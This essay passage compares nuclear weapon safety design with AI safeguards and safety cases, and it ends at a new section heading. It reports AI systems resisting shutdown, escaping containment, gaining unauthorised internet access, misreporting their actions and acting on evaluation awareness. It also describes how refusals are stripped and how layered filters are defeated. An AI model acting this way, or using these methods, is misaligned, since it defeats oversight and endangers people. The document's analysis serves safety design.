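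The second bomb fell without a parachute and broke apart. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarises Sandia's analysis from the month after the crash, which found that the impact had turned this bomb's switch to "armed" but had also damaged the electrical contacts, so it could not have detonated. Maggelet agrees that the bomb was safe.

Jones's memo, the 1987 review and the film all say that a single switch kept the first bomb from detonating, and together they are probably better evidence than Maggelet's reading of the component records. But even if Maggelet is right about the first bomb, a designer would have reason to worry. In the second bomb, the crash turned the same kind of switch but also broke the contacts, and another crash might not break them.

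### Testing the safety parts in a fire

Until the late 1960s, weapons designers relied partly on untested assumptions about accidents. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) gives two examples, that soldered joints would separate in a fire and cut off the current, and that a short circuit would turn the weapon into a dud. When Sandia's new safety department tested these ideas, it found that some short circuits led to more dangerous faults. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and a blow could force a switch closed. The department showed the damaged parts to managers and visiting Pentagon officials in what it called the "burned board room".

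Weapons designers could not foresee every possible accident and prepare for each one. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reports that the designers had not anticipated that a weapon might go through extreme cold and then intense heat. After such accidents, Sandia assumed that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity could all occur in one accident, in the worst possible order.

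AI safeguards can also fail in conditions that their designers did not test. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo further. Training on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, undid most of the model's refusals. Training on harmless data also weakened them, though less. A customer could therefore damage a safeguard without meaning to, much as a fire could close a switch. The nuclear practice of deliberately damaging safety parts to see how they fail applies to AI unchanged, and it is cheaper for AI because a lab can copy a model before breaking it.

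### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia's response, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, relies on three principles.

Isolation means keeping energy that could set off the weapon away from the parts that could start a detonation. Designers enclose those parts in a barrier, but the barrier needs a gate, or the weapon could never work. If ordinary electricity could open the gate, it would be useless in a crash, because loose wires could open it too.

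Incompatibility means that the gate responds only to something an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. At Goldsboro, the fall had served as a sign that the crew wanted to attack. Newer weapons require a "unique signal", a complex pattern that Donnell describes as an unambiguous indication of human intent. The weapon does not contain the signal until the crew sends it, and a wrong signal locks the gate permanently. Engineers build the gate's switch, called a strong link, to keep blocking current under stresses that would destroy the equipment around it.

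No strong link can survive every fire, however, so a weapon also needs a weak link, a part it can't detonate without. The weak link fails irreversibly before the barriers do, leaving the weapon permanently unable to detonate. This principle is called inoperability. Wolfgang compares the weak link to the small tube in a ceiling sprinkler, which has to melt and release the water long before the heat can damage the steel sprinkler head.

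The order in which the parts fail matters more than the strength of either. If the weak link fails first, the weapon can no longer detonate by the time heat opens the strong link. If the strong link fails first, a working weapon has no barrier until the weak link fails too. Sandia's engineers call this the "thermal race", and Wolfgang compares it to a race to melt between an ice-cream bar and a steel lock. In another of his examples, a power line falls on a weapon without starting a fire. The weak link stays intact, so the weapon could still detonate, but the undamaged strong links keep the current out. If a fire then starts, the weak link melts before the strong links soften.

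A weapon designed this way has what Sandia calls assured safety, meaning it stays safe in any accident, even one nobody foresaw. Donnell admits that parts of every design fall short of the perfection the term implies.

A fourth principle, independence, connects the design to the one-in-a-million limit. Testing can't show that a single part fails only once in a million accidents, because the test would use up far more parts than the factory will ever make. Engineers instead combine two subsystems that each fail no more than once in 1,000 times and multiply the probabilities. This works only if the two fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that in 1 accident out of 10,000 a single cause disables both. The total risk is then about

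1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/9,900,

roughly 100 times the figure that multiplication alone would give.

The United States was slow to apply the principles it had worked out. According to the National Security Archive, a review in the mid-1970s found that nobody could calculate how unsafe the existing weapons were in some kinds of accident. Because no accidental detonation had ever occurred, senior officials reasoned that they could order more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. This disturbed Sandia's experts, whose new studies named four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979 and made changes, but the same four weapons remained a concern. Weaver reports that in 1990 only half the stockpile had the new design. AI labs can replace a model on their own computers within days, so they have less excuse for continuing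 to run one with a known flaw.

### Four AI safeguards compared

Labs rely on several kinds of barrier. Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Filters are separate programs that block dangerous inputs or outputs. Sealed test environments keep an AI agent away from outside systems, and shutdown stops it from running. A lab applying Sandia's principles would ask whether each barrier is independent of the model, whether it rests on a law of nature, and whether it is passive, meaning that it protects without anything having to detect the danger and act.

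| Safeguard | Independent of the model? | Passive? | Rests on a law of nature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | No | No | No |
| Filter | Partly | No | No |
| Environment sealed by software | Partly | Partly | No |
| Environment with no outside connection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cutting the power | Yes, if the agent cannot reach the controls | No | Yes |

Refusal training is the weakest of these by Sandia's standards because it is part of the model it is supposed to restrain. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), studied 13 chat models with published weights and found that a single pattern of internal activity largely controlled refusals in each. When they erased the pattern, the models answered harmful requests and kept nearly all their other abilities. On Jones's account, the first Goldsboro bomb was in much the same position,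 with only one switch preventing a nuclear explosion.

A filter is more independent, and a lab can make it fail safely by blocking all answers if the filter crashes. That rule transfers from weapons unchanged. But most filters are themselves trained networks, and a disguised request that fools the model may fool the filter too, especially if both learned from similar data. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this problem for seven alignment techniques (methods of making AI systems behave safely) and seven conditions in which such techniques can fail. Using several techniques adds protection only to the extent that they fail in different conditions. A regulator should therefore not let a lab multiply the failure rates of its safeguards until the lab has shown that they fail independently.

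Isolation transfers best to test environments. A computer with no cable or radio link to the outside cannot send data over a network, however capable the agent running on it. An environment sealed by software is weaker because the boundary is a program that may contain flaws. OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly sealed one in July 2026. Even a disconnected computer needs a gate, since researchers have to see the results. They can keep the gate narrow, for example by letting out only a score and not code that someone might run elsewhere.

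Incompatibility, the principle that a barrier should open only for a unique signal, needs a change for AI agents. In a weapon, the signal only has to be something that an accident won't produce by chance. But an agent that needs permission to delete a database or contact an outside computer could find the permission code in a file and use it, so the code must be secret as well as unusual. One solution is to keep it on a physical key held by an employee, who approves each action separately. The nuclear rule that the signal is never stored in the weapon applies without change, because an agent should never have access to its own permission codes.

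Cutting the power is the nearest thing AI has to inoperability, since no model can run without electricity. But it works only if someone notices the danger in time, the model is not running anywhere else, and the controls are out of its reach. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would soon shut down their computer. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Conflicting instructions may explain much of the first result, but the shutdown mechanism was poorly designed either way, because the model could edit the script.

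A lab could make shutdown more passive by having an agent's access to computing power expire every hour unless a person renewed it. If nobody was paying attention, the agent would stop. Trains have long used a similar device, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go of a handle or pedal.

### Why a network has no melting point

A weak link is predictable because an alloy melts at the same temperature in every fire. Donnell calls such properties "first principles of physics and chemistry". Engineers can measure the melting point of a small sample, compare it with the temperature at which the strong link fails, and predict which link will fail first, even in a fire nobody anticipated.

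Nobody knows of an equivalent property in a trained network. Its dangerous abilities and its refusals are both patterns in the same weights, and no theory predicts which will disappear first when someone tampers with them. The experiments by Qi, Arditi and their colleagues removed the refusals but left most of the abilities intact. The inoperability principle therefore does not apply to refusal training as labs now practise it.

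The second obstacle is that people and agents, unlike a fire, can keep trying and learn from failed attempts. If a safeguard fails for 1 in 1,000 different prompts, someone who tries 5,000 of them at random has a chance of success of

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%.

An attacker may also be able to defeat the layers one at a time. Suppose a request has to get past two independent safeguards, each of which fails 1 time in 1,000. Getting past both by luck would take about a million attempts. But if the system reveals which safeguard blocked each request, the attacker needs only about 1,000 attempts to find a phrase that defeats the first, and about 1,000 more to defeat the second while keeping that phrase, for a total of about 2,000.

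In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on a chatbot they had built with filters on its input and output. A conventional attack never succeeded on their set of clearly harmful requests, but one that targeted the layers in turn succeeded 71% of the time. One remedy is to hide which layer blocked a request. Another is to limit the number of attempts, as a strong link does by locking after a wrong signal. A lab can suspend an account, but the attacker can open another one, so this protection depends on how well the lab checks who its customers are.

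Assured safety does not transfer to the AI model. A lab can come closer to assured safety with the equipment around the model, such as disconnected computers and expiring permissions, because the safety of that equipment does not depend on what the model has learned.

### Building safety in from the start

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing what the model learns. Labs generally train a model on a huge collection of text and then teach it to behave well, which the paper compares to "putting lipstick on a pig". Aydin and colleagues base their alternative on the history of nuclear reactors. The first designs had inherent weaknesses, which engineers controlled with added safety devices. These devices mostly worked but could fail in exceptional circumstances, as at Chernobyl in 1986. Engineers then put much more research into reactors that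 are safe by design.

One proposal is to rewrite the training text so that values are part of it from the first word. The model would read everything through a single narrator. It might learn about forestry, for instance, from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. It would meet simple ideas before hard moral questions. The aim is to make knowledge, skills and values difficult to separate. If the model could not function without its values, anyone who removed them would also destroy its dangerous abilities, so the values would act something like a weapon's weak link.

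The paper reports no experiment showing that this would happen. It cites one earlier study as encouraging. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues marked undesirable text during the first stage of training and cut the models' rate of undesirable output by up to a factor of ten. Those models were very small by current standards, and producing less undesirable text is a much weaker result than being unable to work without good values. The proposal would also use existing models to rewrite the text, so the new model might inherit their hidden faults. Aydin and colleagues accept that their method might be only one more layer of protection.

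Reactor engineers have much stronger evidence for safety by design. In a test on 3 April 1986, engineers in Idaho disabled an experimental reactor's automatic shutdown and switched off its main cooling pumps at full power. The core heated up and expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction died down by itself. The engineers could predict this because thermal expansion is a law of nature. A comparable test of an AI model would remove its refusals and filters, let attackers retrain it, and see whether it could still do harm.

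O'Brien and colleagues tested something close to this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of fairly small models, then tried to teach the models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, and the filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. This method is closer to the early practice of keeping the nuclear core out of the bomb than to a weak link, because it protects by leaving something out. It also works better than refusal training for a model whose weights the developer intends to publish. It would be less useful against cyberattacks, because breaking into software takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

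### Coded locks and rival states

The three principles protect against accidents. A thief or a disloyal officer who had the weapon and the proper signal could still use it. Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, guard against this. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, many of which were on bases shared with allied forces. The code comes from a higher authority, so the people who hold the weapon cannot use it by themselves. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

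Copying this arrangement for AI would require someone other than the operator to hold a code that the model needs to run. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., RAND, 2024) describes one possibility, a chip that stops working after a set amount of use unless it receives a new licence. This would lock the hardware and not the weights, so a thief could still run a stolen model on chips without the lock. The lock would also have to be hard to remove, even for an owner with a workshop and plenty of time.

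A government that develops such a lock must also decide whether to share it with rivals, since an accident in one country can harm others. Weaver reports that a Sandia study and a NATO workshop in the mid-1990s both favoured discussing nuclear safety among the five recognised nuclear states, preferably through informal exchanges rather than a summit. Both also saw risks: safer designs might let an adversary keep its weapons at higher readiness, and engineers might give away other secrets.

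In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied American decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. He argued that whether such help succeeds depends on the complexity of the technology as well as the politics. American officials could explain the basic idea of a coded lock in public, and did so in 1962, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to build its own. A more advanced lock is part of the warhead's design, so sharing it requires engineers from both countries to work together closely enough to pass on skills that are hard to write down. This requires trust and may expose secrets.

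If Ding is right, rival labs and governments could begin by sharing AI safeguards that are simple to describe, such as filters that block everything when they crash and permissions that expire. Anyone can publish these without revealing how to build a better model. Methods that depend on training details, such as which data to leave out, would be harder to share because those details are among the secrets labs most want to keep from each other.

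## Showing that a system is safe before it is trained or released

Engineers who design a good barrier must still convince other people that it will hold. Donnell explains that Sandia writes a specification for each American warhead showing how the design meets every safety requirement, and that assessors inside and outside the laboratory review the work. British regulators ask for a similar document, called a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and the method has since spread to military aircraft, offshore oil, hospitals and high-rise buildings.

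A safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer defines the system and its use, lists the hazards and traces their causes. It then gathers evidence, argues that the remaining risk is within the acceptable limit, and invites others to find mistakes.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to repair faults in its billing software. The agent can read all the company's code, write changes and test them on a disconnected computer. Automated checks scan each change, and an engineer has to approve it before it goes live. If another company used the same model but let it publish its own changes, that would be a different system and would need a different safety case.

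### Tracing the causes of an accident

The company starts by listing what could go wrong. The agent might put a harmful change into the billing software, delete part of the code, or send customer records to a stranger. Engineers record each hazard in a hazard log, with the name of the person responsible for dealing with it, and update the log for as long as the system is in use.

To find the causes of a hazard, engineers can use fault-tree analysis, which works backwards from the accident. Bell Laboratories invented it in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. In the billing example, a harmful change could reach customers by two routes. The agent could write one that both the checks and the engineer miss, or it could find a password in the code and publish a change directly. Suppose that for each change the agent makes, the probability of the route through the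 checks is

1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200,000,

and the probability of the password route is 1/50,000. The total is

1/200,000 + 1/50,000 = 1/40,000.

At 10,000 changes a year, the company should expect a harmful one to reach customers about every four years. Hiring a second engineer to review changes would lengthen that interval only to about five years, because most of the risk comes from the password. Removing passwords from the code would lengthen it to 20 years. Sandia also uses fault trees to find the single faults that could defeat a weapon's safety, and it controls the parts involved more strictly during design and manufacture.

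In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers take each part of a system in turn, ask how it could fail, and trace the consequences. The US military published a procedure for it in 1949. Engineers might discover that the review screen cuts off long changes after 500 lines, or that a software update reconnects the test computer to the network. Someone drawing a fault tree could easily overlook either problem.

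Analysts use both methods to find things that could break. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. The first Goldsboro bomb came close to such an accident. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst names the losses to prevent, maps who or what controls each part of the system, and looks for ways each control action could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take the action, take it when it does harm, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. In the billing example, the engineer might approve a change before the test results arrive, or approve one that the agent then edits. The analyst also looks for possible causes, such as the agent submitting 200 changes a day when the engineer has an hour to read them.

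STPA probably suits AI agents best, because an agent can do damage while pursuing exactly the task people gave it. AI labs more often rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Khlaaf and Myers West object that labs have substituted red-teaming for hazard analysis, even though red-teaming does not measure harm against any particular use. Red-teaming can help estimate how often the checks in the billing example would miss a harmful change, but testers who attack only the checks will not find out about the password.

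### What testing can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n independent tests all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the results at 95% confidence, one solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would have less than about a 5% chance of passing them all. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can claim a rate below about 1 in 1,000. To claim a rate below one in a million, it needs about three million.

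Sandia could never afford three million destructive tests, and Donnell writes that it is "impossible to test-in safety". He argues that no number of tests would be enough because engineers are too uncertain about the conditions in a real accident.

Running enough tests is easier for AI, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. If each test is a task that takes an agent eight hours, three million tests take 24 million hours, or 100 days on 10,000 copies. The developer also has to judge the results, and if its grading program detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n and the developer needs six million tests. If the developer finds a failure and retrains the model, it must start counting again, because the earlier tests were on a different model.

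Donnell's point about uncertain conditions applies fully to AI. The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved, and concluded that an evaluation should match the kind and length of task the model will do. The company built new tests from these failures and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in use. Such tests can still miss a failure that nobody has yet seen.

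A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years, using software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves unusually well in them. Of three million clean tests, only 300,000 are then evidence about real use, and the bound rises to

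3/300,000 = 1/100,000.

The developer would not know which 300,000 to count. OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set levels at which this blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Tests are much better at revealing danger than at proving safety, since a few failures can be enough to reject a model. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. To show that a model is safe, a developer also has to explain why its design should prevent accidents that tests have not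 covered. Feakins and colleagues make the same point about aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions their engineers made throughout development, not simply because the test aircraft did not crash.

### A short safety case

The company in the billing example decides that it can accept one harmful change in every 100,000, or about one a decade. It removes the passwords from its code and presents this case:

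| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 change in 100,000 harms customers. | A harmful change can reach customers only through the checks or by direct publication. The other claims cover both routes. | Fault tree and hazard log |
| The agent writes a harmful change at most 1 time in 1,000. | The test tasks came from the company's real queue, so the 3/n rule applies. | Specialists found no harmful change in 3,000 tasks |
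| The checks and the engineers stop nearly all harmful changes. | The engineers did not know which changes were tests, and saw only those that had passed the checks. | 2 of 400 planted harmful changes got through |
| The agent cannot publish a change directly. | Publishing requires a physical key that an engineer holds. | Access settings, a search for passwords and failed break-in attempts |

The middle column is what separates a safety case from a pile of test results. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with nothing to explain why the evidence supports it. In the billing case, the figures combine to

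1/1,000 × 2/400 = 1/200,000,

which is half the limit.

The company then invites objections that would undermine its claims, which engineers call "defeaters". A statistician might object that two failures in 400 could be luck. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 63, which would bring the total to 1 in 63,000 and exceed the limit. The company could answer by planting 2,000 harmful changes. If ten got through, the upper bound would be about 1 in 118, and the system would just meet the limit.

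People wrote the planted changes, and an agent trying to hide a harmful change might write a subtler one. To test this, the company could ask another copy of the model to write changes designed to fool the engineers, and measure how many got through.

The hardest objection to answer is that the agent behaved well in all 3,000 tasks because it knew that specialists were watching. More tests of the same kind would not answer this. The company could instead assume that the agent will try to do harm, just as engineers applying the Walske criteria assume that an accident has happened. The remaining safeguards let through 1 attempt in 200. This is far above the limit, so the company would have to restrict what the agent may change.

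British regulators expect the owner of a risk to meet the limit and also to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a phrase that Sandia's own policy uses. The owner must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP for AI because ordinary risk calculations don't work for the worst outcomes. If one counts human extinction as infinitely bad, even a tiny probability of it gives an infinite risk. A developer can still reach a decision using ALARP. But it is a loose standard for a lab to apply to itself, because the lab pays for the safeguards while other people bear most of the risk. A regulator should therefore use it in addition to a fixed limit.

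### SUBSAFE and its evidence rule

On 10 April 1963 the US submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst in the engine room and that the flooding had led the reactor to shut down. The crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to rise. During the submarine's last overhaul, a shipyard had tested 145 brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14% below standard. It left most of the submarine's roughly 3,000 joints untested, although the result suggested that hundreds might be defective.

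Later that year the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to certify that a submarine's hull and pipes will keep the sea out and that the crew can get to the surface if water comes in. It does not cover fires, weapons or the reactor, which other programmes handle.

Under SUBSAFE, the Navy accepts only "objective quality evidence", a statement of fact that is based on an observation, measurement or test and that someone else can verify. If the record for a weld is missing, the Navy will not certify it, however skilled the welder was. Certification also lapses when someone disturbs the work. A crew that opens a certified pipe must record why, then test the pipe again and document the result before the submarine can dive.

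Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a House committee in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and that it had never lost one certified under SUBSAFE. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, did not have the certification. This record is still intact, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the three submarines lost between the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, only Thresher sank in the kind of accident that the programme addresses. Cochino had battery explosions and Stickleback collided with a ship. One such loss in 18 years implies about 3.5 in the 63 years since, and the chance of having none would be

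e^(−3.5) ≈ 3%.

Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though better steel and training may have helped too.

The evidence rule applies to AI without changes. A lab that claims to have tested a model extensively should be able to produce the logs, and an outsider should be able to check that nobody has altered them. The rule about disturbed work needs adapting because AI developers change their systems much more often than navies open pipes. A lab could list the changes that cancel a safety case, such as further training, a new tool or wider network access, and decide in advance which tests to repeat after each.

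### Nimrod and paper safety

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. Over the previous few years the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

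In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the production of this safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". BAE presented the work as complete although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. It rated a fuel leak near the hot pipe as improbable, though leaks were common in the fleet. QinetiQ endorsed the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave found that most of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the crash.

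People who write a safety case know which conclusion their employer wants, and they can usually find evidence for it. Engineers call this "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues note a similar complaint about AI from Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Haddon-Cave wanted to shorten safety cases and rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. The name probably matters less than whether a competent person is assigned to argue that the system is dangerous.

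AI labs are at risk of the same failure. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in autumn 2026. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough and that people needed to look beyond rules and laws to culture. If a regulator required safety cases but checked only that they existed, labs would probably produce documents like the Nimrod safety case.

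### What AI labs produce

In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of how it might argue that a future model was safe. One relied on examining the model's internals, another on controls that would stop even a hostile model, and the third on showing that training gave the model no reason to become hostile. Anthropic wrote that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages and should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), warned that the method was at an early stage, that nobody knew how to assure more dangerous systems reliably, and that developers and regulators needed more capacity to review the results.

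Anthropic later went beyond sketches and wrote a report arguing that there was very little risk from a model acting against its developers' wishes. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, describes the report in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. Outside reviewers disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion. Anthropic then promised similar reports for all future models that advance the frontier.

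Labs usually publish a system card with a new model. It describes the model's tests and safeguards, and contains much of the evidence that a safety case would need. But system cards generally don't set a limit on the risk or argue that the evidence shows the model is within it, so readers have to judge for themselves whether a 2% failure rate on some test is reassuring.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter practice, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous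 as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, gives more detail. The documentation would cover how the lab trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team would write a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and estimates the risk independently. The training team would have to reply. Senior leaders would then review the case, and each could veto the run. The lab would keep tamper-proof records of what its agents did, much as SUBSAFE keeps verifiable records of each weld. If someone found a flaw that undermined the case, the lab would follow a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

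The dissent report is the proposal's best protection against another failure like Nimrod, provided that its author's career does not depend on the people running the training. The proposal is weaker on limits, because OpenAI has not published a maximum acceptable risk for a training run. Mowshowitz approves of the guidelines but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worries about relying on a list of possible dangers. Sandia addressed the same worry with assured safety, which no AI lab can yet show for a trained model.

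By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases as a new process. It also signed agreements that month with four outside organisations to assess its models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

- Training did not reward subversion, meaning that it gave the models no incentive to work covertly against their developers.
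- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

These claims depend on one another, as claims in a safety case should. If a model could hide its reasoning, the absence of known attempts would be much weaker evidence, so Apollo's finding on detection affects how much anyone can trust the findings on tests and internal use.

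### Why training needs its own case

Unlike a warhead on the assembly line, which does nothing by itself, an AI model in reinforcement learning may run code and use tools from the first day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. A safety case written for the model's release would have come too late to address that risk.

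Most existing rules focus on release. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models and, in some cases, the risk that a model used internally will get round oversight. Feakins and colleagues find the same emphasis in research on AI safety cases. They argue that a case should begin before development, when a lab can still change the training data or the design, and should continue until the lab retires the model.

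It is hard to show that a training run is safe, partly because the model changes throughout, so a test of its behaviour may be out of date within days. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model. OpenAI now says that frontier training should have no live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the systems that contain them. The Straits Times reports that these attempts exposed previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

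Monitoring has to compensate for gaps in containment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aimed in August to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and expected staff to pause the activity if they could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An agent can do a great deal in an hour. The September proposal improves on this by pausing the run automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

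During a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a serious gap in OpenAI's monitoring that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches when they reported in October. Under SUBSAFE's rule, an unverified repair would not count as evidence, so a run that depended on the monitoring would have to wait until the patches were verified.

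A regulator also needs to decide when a new case is due. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, OpenAI has proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal bases the levels on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that labs' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A rule based on perplexity alone could therefore miss a model that became more dangerous by learning to reason better. Requiring a case before every large reinforcement-learning run would avoid that problem, though it would also cover some harmless runs.

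### Can a general-purpose model have a safety case?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody can assess whether an AI model is safe in general, because its safety depends on what people use it for. An aviation authority certifies an aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and has no test for vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on puzzles is poor evidence that it can safely help choose military targets. They warn that by borrowing the term "safety case", labs may lead officials to approve systems that only look safe.

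Feakins and colleagues agree that AI researchers have borrowed the term without much of the method, but they think the method can be repaired. Their example starts from the goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Under this goal they list two events to prevent: the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each event, they look for evidence from development, release and later monitoring. This makes the case more thorough but does not answer Khlaaf and Myers West's objection, because the goal specifies neither a use nor an acceptable probability. Feakins and colleagues themselves ask who should decide how much damage a misaligned model must be able to do before it counts as a hazard.

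Other industries have partly solved the problem. Carmakers buy components, such as computer chips, that the supplier designed without knowing which car they would go into. Under ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard, the supplier states its assumptions about how carmakers will use the part and shows that the part is safe if those assumptions hold. The carmaker then has to check that they hold for its own car. European railway standards separate the safety case for a product from the case for each place where it is used. An AI lab could write a case for its model with assumptions such as "no access to passwords" and "a person approves each change", and the billing company would have to show that it met them. Khlaaf and Myers West leave some room for this approach, since they would accept an assessment of a system's deployment against a range of agreed thresholds as well as one of a single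 use.

For some hazards, a lab may not need to specify how its model will be used. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes an inability argument, which holds that a model is too weak to cause a given catastrophe even if people try to make it. A sound inability argument covers every customer. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have built a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. But the argument stops holding as models improve. In August 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, so a safety case for Astra would have to rely on safeguards, which depend on the deployment setting.

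The objection is weakest against safety cases for training, because the developer knows which computers it will use, which tools the model will have and who will monitor it. The use and setting are as definite as those of a missile in its silo. A regulator could require these safety cases now and set the limit on risk separately. The objection is strongest when a model's weights are published, because the developer cannot know who will run the model, what hardware they will use or how much they will retrain it. A safety case for such a model can rely only on what the model would still be unable to do after someone had tried to teach it.

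## Giving outsiders the power to inspect and to stop work

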